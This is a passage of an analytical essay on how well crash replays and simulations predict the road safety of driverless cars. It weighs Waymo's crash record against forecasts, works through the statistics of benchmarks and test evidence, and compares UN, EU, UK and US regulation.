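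The choice of benchmark affects the size of the benefit more than its direction. In San Francisco, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes by the IIHS study's method, based on only five crashes, and 90% fewer by Waymo's own method.

Neither comparison covers motorways, so neither supports a claim about them. On ordinary streets, nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also did a larger share of their driving on such streets than human drivers did, lower speeds could explain some of the reduction in severe crashes. Researchers can't correct for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities.

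About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the benefit, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

A simpler mistake is to compare an automated car's crash rate with the wrong human rate, which can make the car look almost twice as dangerous as it is. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles, so each vehicle was in an average of 3.3 crashes per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3.

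Critics can also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. No similar figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

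The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist recommends that researchers count the same kinds of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers, match the places and dates, and report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Miles per crash can mislead because equal increases can reflect different reductions in the crash rate. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while an increase from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

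*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, recommends that companies publish the benchmark in advance, justify the period covered and give independent researchers access to the data. Otherwise, a company could stop counting when its figures looked good and report a misleadingly low crash rate. Waymo doesn't seem to have done this, as its results have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the current 82%.

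Company authorship remains a fair concern because Waymo's staff chose the benchmark, wrote most of the studies and have an interest in the answer. But Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculation. The IIHS study is more independent, but Waymo supplied its own mileage figures, and two of the study's three researchers helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

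### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes of automated cars in the period they studied, while human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

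People have since died in crashes involving Waymo cars. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo car and another car behind it were waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV hit them from behind, killing one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Later, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, was hit by another car and died, according to the same newsletter's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

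The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and found no record establishing that a Waymo caused a death. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Even if the firm's count is complete, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

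Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Instead, it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that combined category would be a poor guide to deaths if the software's rare failures were unusually deadly. Showing a death rate below the national average would take 272 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven close to that many miles, but there have been deaths during them.

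### How well the forecasts held up

Waymo's record doesn't refute the IIHS forecast, because Waymo's cars don't take the risks that the forecast assumed. PAVE's 72% is close to the 68% that IIHS later measured partly by coincidence. PAVE estimated the share of serious crashes nationwide that would disappear if every vehicle were automated, while IIHS measured one fleet on city streets full of human drivers, who can still hit its cars.

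The French forecast can be compared more closely with Waymo's record. When a car hits a pedestrian, replacing every car on the road has the same effect as replacing only that car, so the two measure nearly the same thing for the crashes in this table.

| Injury crashes of a car with | French forecast | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian | 66–69% fewer | 93% fewer |
| a cyclist | 31–48% fewer | 86% fewer |
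| a motorcyclist | 28–75% fewer | 82% fewer |
| nobody else | 100% fewer (assumed) | 97% fewer |

The experts seem to have been too pessimistic about people outside the car. They may have considered whether an automated car could stop once a cyclist swerved, and underestimated how much it helps to be driving slowly and leaving room already. French country roads are also more dangerous than the streets Waymo uses, so the gap between forecast and record may be smaller than it looks. The IIHS study can't confirm the benefit for cyclists. It found three cyclist crashes, a rate 19% above the human one, but with so few cases the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

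The Chandler replay came closer to the road record. The software avoided 92% of the simulated crashes, and front-to-rear crashes were its weak point, as they were on the road. It avoided 53 of 57 intersection crashes but only two of five front-to-rear ones, while on the road Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

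A matching pattern is better evidence than a matching total, because a simulator that overstated the software's performance everywhere would have hidden the weak point. Still, it was predictable without a simulator that a car waiting at a red light can't avoid being hit from behind. The software's role in the crashes also matches. The replayed software failed only as the responder, and Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a later review by Understanding AI of 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, also found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

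The agreement has limits because the two sets of crashes differ so much. Waymo replayed fatal crashes in one suburb with its February 2021 software, while the road record consists mostly of minor injuries in five metropolitan areas with many later software versions. Subtracting the 82% from the 92% would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the new crashes the software causes.

The Chandler simulations did not include passengers getting out of the car, so they left out some harms that occurred on the road. Of the 45 serious crashes that Understanding AI examined, three happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path, and these caused two of the seven significant injuries. Passengers in human-driven taxis also do this, so these harms are not necessarily new.

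The replay alone also cannot be credited with predicting the road record. Waymo ran many other tests before it put each version of the software on the road, and it chose where and when to expand. Software that did well in the replay but badly in the other tests would probably never have carried passengers.

### Looking for a good replay and a bad record

A fair test of the method would include systems that did well in replays and then badly on the road. There seems to be no documented case in driving, but this is only mildly reassuring, because Waymo is the only company with both a detailed published replay and enough public mileage to check it against. Nuro and Aurora have published replays but have no comparable road record. Companies also have little reason to publish poor replays.

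Cruise would be an obvious candidate for comparing forecasts with road records. It stopped driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars, but couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise had released too little mileage data. Companies still don't have to report mileage, and IIHS president David Harkey considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

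Waymo's success is also weak evidence about other software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The result shows how much safety can differ between two systems designed to drive without a human. It does not supply the missing counterexample of a system that tested well but did badly on the road, because Autoware did badly in testing.

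The nearest case on the road is partial automation, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. IIHS compared insurance claims and police-reported crashes for BMW and Nissan cars with and without it, and found little evidence that it prevents crashes, although people had expected it to. No replay seems to have forecast a benefit for those systems, so the finding doesn't show that a replay forecast was wrong.

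In medicine, replaying past cases did not accurately predict how well early software for reading mammograms would work in practice. That software needed a radiologist to act on its marks, much as partial automation needs an attentive driver. Waymo's software brakes without human approval, which may be one reason its replay predicted later results more accurately.

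## Whether replays can support a decision to deploy

Waymo's road record is now better evidence about its cars than any replay, but the company had no such record when it first sent out cars without a driver. Scanlon and colleagues point out that estimates made at the launch of any new safety technology rest on testing alone, because a road record takes time to build up. Whether a replay is good enough to act on in the meantime depends on the decision.

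### Four decisions

The easiest decision for replays to support is whether to continue developing a system. The reconstructions have to be realistic enough that a failure reveals a real flaw, and the system must not have trained on the same cases, or its successes will mislead the engineers. It doesn't matter yet how an ordinary human would have done or whether the system would cause new crashes, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator. Engineers can check the simulator by restaging a few cases on a test track.

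In a supervised trial, the system works in the real world while a person stands ready to step in. New kinds of mistake are tolerable if the person catches them, so the trial's safety depends heavily on how people behave around the system. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Replaying crashes with the software alone does not measure the risk of an inattentive supervisor. Before the trial, developers need to measure how attentive supervisors stay and how quickly they take over. Silent running avoids this risk because nobody acts on the system's output.

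Once a company removes the supervisor, even from a small fleet, nobody is there to catch new harms, so it needs a fair human baseline and an estimate of those harms from uneventful cases and supervised driving. The replayed cases only have to represent the streets or clinics where the system will first operate. Even without proof that the system is safer, it may be enough at this stage to show that the system is unlikely to be much more dangerous than people and that the company can stop it quickly.

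Replacing humans widely requires all six premises to hold across a whole country for years. Deployment can undermine some of them, since attackers have more reason to study a system that everyone uses. Expansion also changes the mix of cases. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. The fleet's early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense districts, and the estimated human crash rate for its routes was over 30% above that average.

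By then, researchers should have crash rates or randomised trials to rely on. In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues note that forecasts lose value as deployment grows, and warn against applying one manufacturer's results to another. Replays remain useful for testing each software update before its release.

### How far a good result should move belief

Suppose 200 driving systems take the same replay test. Half are safer than human drivers and half are less safe, but nobody knows which are which. Of the 100 safer systems, 95 pass. So do 60 of the less safe ones, because they also never drive drunk or fall asleep, and such errors cause many of the crashes in the record. Of the 155 systems that pass, 95 (61%) are safer. A pass should therefore raise confidence that a system is safer from 50% to only 61%.

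The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, which here is 95/60, or about 1.6. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so the starting point also matters. Someone who starts at 10% should end at 15%, and someone who starts at 90% should end at 93%.

A failure would be much more informative than a pass, so a test like this is better at ruling out bad systems than at confirming good ones. Only five of the safer systems fail, compared with 40 of the less safe ones, so a failure lowers confidence that a system is safer from 50% to 11%.

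These pass rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because so far only Waymo has published enough replay results and mileage to compare.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety if less safe systems rarely pass it. Researchers could drop the crashes that almost any software would avoid and keep those in which the software has to respond to someone else's mistake. If 80 of the safer systems and 20 of the less safe ones passed this harder test, a pass would raise confidence that a system is one of the safer ones from 50% to 80%, although more of the safer systems would fail.

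Replaying conflicts that humans handled safely could help even more. Suppose the safer systems crash in one of every 10,000 such conflicts and the less safe ones in one of every 1,000. If the test contains 3,000 of these conflicts and a single crash means failure, about 74 of the safer systems pass and only five of the less safe ones. A pass then raises confidence that a system is one of the safer ones to 94%. The test works only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the less safe systems crash.

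More replays of the same kind add little evidence, because software that passes one set of crashes because it cannot be drunk will pass the next set for the same reason. A pass also provides almost no evidence if developers can choose which results to publish. Suppose every developer tries three sets of crashes and publishes only the best result. If the results are independent, about 94 of every 100 less safe systems will pass at least one set, and so will practically all of the safer ones. A published pass then raises confidence that a system is safer to only 52%.

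### Replay as part of a safety case

A safety case lets a company combine a replay with other evidence. It starts from a broad claim, for example that a taxi service in a particular city poses no unreasonable risk, and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. A replay can support the claim that the software handles other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver. The company needs data from ordinary driving to show that the software rarely starts conflicts itself, and deliberate fault tests to show that the car stops safely when a sensor fails.

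Some requirements can be checked case by case. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a minimum following distance, which a car either keeps or doesn't. For more general requirements, the paper calls for a convincing argument backed by quantified evidence. "Safer than a careful driver" is a general requirement, so even a long list of passed replays needs an argument that connects it to the claim.

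*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo decides when its software is ready. The company identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria for matters such as avoiding incidents, completing trips and obeying traffic rules. It then assesses whether the criteria are complete and whether the evidence and reasoning are trustworthy. After release, it keeps monitoring the cars for hazards it missed.

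One part of this method, collision avoidance testing, uses scenarios drawn from human crash data, Waymo's own test driving and experts' knowledge of the system and its operating domain. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described it in 2022. The test covers only conflicts that other road users start, and Waymo judges the software against NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. Because the test leaves out the initiator's role, it is more discriminating than the full Chandler replay.

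A safety case also has a weakness because the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A perfect replay score could similarly encourage people to assume that an AI system is safe.

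### What regulators accept

Several regulators now compare automated cars with a better-than-average human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle of the UN's new rules is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. British law sets almost the same standard, and the UK government (2022) has stated that such a driver is safer than the average one. A replay that shows only that the AI does better than the drivers who crashed therefore falls well short of showing that it meets this standard.

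The standard does not specify how to measure such a driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, and allows them to use either a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. A replay that includes a model like NIEON would suit the first approach. It would be less useful for the second, which could cover ordinary driving, such as how a car passes a school without incident.

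None of these regulators treats a replay as sufficient. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The law firm Shoosmiths concludes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is enough.

The UN regulation on approving such vehicles is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

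The European Union has had its own rules since 2022. Manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and, according to the text on EUR-Lex, must take account of accident data, competent and careful driving, and the state of technology. A footnote suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for 1,500 cars each driving ten hours a day. A manufacturer therefore can't show this through test driving before launch and has to rely heavily on simulation and argument.

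Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists past accidents as one of several sources of test scenarios. Another source is near-accidents that people avoided by interacting with each other. According to the guidance, these near-accidents are likely to become accidents in automated driving, and a record of crashes omits them.

The EU also limits the harm a wrong approval could do by letting manufacturers register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. This seems a sensible place to start, because a mistake there is least likely to kill anyone.

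Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to match careful drivers. The safety principles under the Act must also aim to make British roads safer with these vehicles than without them, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Replaying crashes can't show that a vehicle will make roads safer, because it leaves out new harms the vehicle might cause.

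The principles are still in draft. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on them in June, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the final version will guide the authorisation of vehicles and a yearly evaluation of each fleet, with the full framework due by late 2027. The yearly evaluation gives the government a chance to correct a decision that it based on testing.

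American manufacturers don't need federal approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. A company can therefore publish a replay that no federal regulator has judged. UN News lists the United States among the supporters of the UN rules, but the country is not a party to the treaty behind Regulation 185. A parallel technical regulation could apply there only if NHTSA wrote it into American rules.

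Some states fill part of the gap. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and serving the public, so a company has to justify each step. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, relies much more on past cases. A company whose software reads medical images can often submit a retrospective reader study, in which doctors read stored images with and without the AI. In 2019, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues published such a study of Transpara, the system later used in the MASAI trial. Fourteen radiologists read mammograms from 240 women, 100 of whom had cancer. They caught 86% of the cancers with the AI and 83% without it, and the AI did not increase false alarms.

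This is a better test than replaying missed cancers, because it includes healthy women and lets the doctor decide. But about 42% of these women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% at an ordinary screening, so the radiologists had far more reason to take a mark seriously. They also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answer. Since 2020, the FDA has put much of this detection software in a middle risk class. For this class, it requires evidence that the software improves doctors' reading, but not that patients live longer. Early computer-aided detection showed that better reading doesn't guarantee longer survival.

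### Acting early or waiting

Waiting for better evidence leads to avoidable deaths if the AI really is safer. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. Starting early helps partly because the software in the model improves as the cars drive more.

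Airbags are a precedent for accepting some new harms. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, and had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. Manufacturers redesigned them to reduce the danger, for instance to people sitting too close. Many more people would have died if regulators had insisted on airbags that never killed anyone. But airbags killed different people from those they saved, and some of those killed would have survived their crashes without one.

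The main reply to Kalra and Groves is that they assume the cars are already safer. Their argument can help someone decide when to deploy a system known to be 10% safer, but a replay can't establish that a system is 10% safer. Suppose a system is either 10% safer than human drivers or 20% more dangerous, and a replay has made someone 61% confident that it is safer. American roads had 39,345 deaths in 2024, according to the same paper by Scanlon and colleagues. If this system did all the driving, it would save about 3,900 lives a year if it is safer and cause about 7,900 more deaths a year if it is more dangerous. On average, deaths would rise by roughly 650 a year. Deployment on this scale would save lives on average only if confidence that the system is safer were above two thirds.

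A small deployment could show whether a system is safer than human drivers while risking few additional deaths. Over 300 million miles, human drivers would kill about 3.6 people at the 2024 rate. A system that is 20% more dangerous would be expected to kill about 4.3, which is less than one more, and the safer system about 3.2. Those numbers are too close for deaths alone to reveal which kind of system was deployed. But human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about 1,200 police-reported crashes over that distance. If the same percentages applied to crashes, the safer system would have about 1,100 and the more dangerous one about 1,460, a difference that is easy to detect.

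Gradual deployment seems the best answer to both sides. Only driving can provide the missing evidence, so a company that waits for proof before any deployment could wait forever, but it can gather that evidence without replacing every driver. Deploying too fast can also delay the benefits that Kalra and Groves want. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service after the San Francisco crash, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

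### A replay that would deserve weight

A replay could better support these decisions if researchers designed it to be hard for a less safe system to pass. The table lists eight features that would help, with the existing work that comes closest to each.

| Feature | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Case list fixed before the software runs | Waymo's Chandler study took every fatal crash in one place and period | A public commitment made beforehand |
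| Full census of failures | The Chandler study again | About a third of the crashes, which Waymo could not simulate |
| Cases unseen in development | SE Labs tested an old antivirus model on later malware | A free choice of model, since Cylance picked which one to submit |
| Comparison human in the same events | Warren and colleagues had doctors settle cases with and without AI | An equivalent in driving, where the human is only a model |
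| Matched uneventful cases | Nuro replayed 250,000 miles of ordinary driving | Matching with the crashes by place and type of conflict |
| Uncertainty reported | Nuro gives each conflict a probability of collision | Errors in the simulator and the reconstructions |
| Outside access | Researchers outside Baidu replayed crashes with its Apollo software | Access to the software in most commercial driverless taxis |
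| Forecast registered for later checking | The US Air Force predicted how many F-16 pilots automatic recovery would save | A similar forecast from a developer of driverless cars |

No driving replay comes close to having all eight, and Aurora's replays of truck crashes have almost none of them.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Wimmer and colleagues already ask researchers to document where their cases come from and how they selected them, so publishing the selection rule in advance would take little extra work. Companies find outside access harder to accept because their software is valuable, but they could let an independent laboratory run the replays without handing over their code.

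A registered forecast has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. Wimmer and colleagues' example of a well-defined research question specifies the technology, the share of cars that have it, the crash type, the road type, the region and the year. A developer could similarly forecast that over its first 20 million miles in a new city, its cars will have at least 70% fewer injury crashes at intersections and at least 30% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. It would also have to name the human benchmark before the cars start driving. If the forecast failed, researchers would learn something about replays as well as about the cars.

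Two of the features conflict, because once outsiders can see a list of cases, developers can train on it and the cases are no longer unseen. An independent body could avoid this by keeping the newest crashes secret, running each company's current software on them and publishing them only afterwards. It would not run out of cases, because American drivers have tens of thousands of fatal crashes every year.
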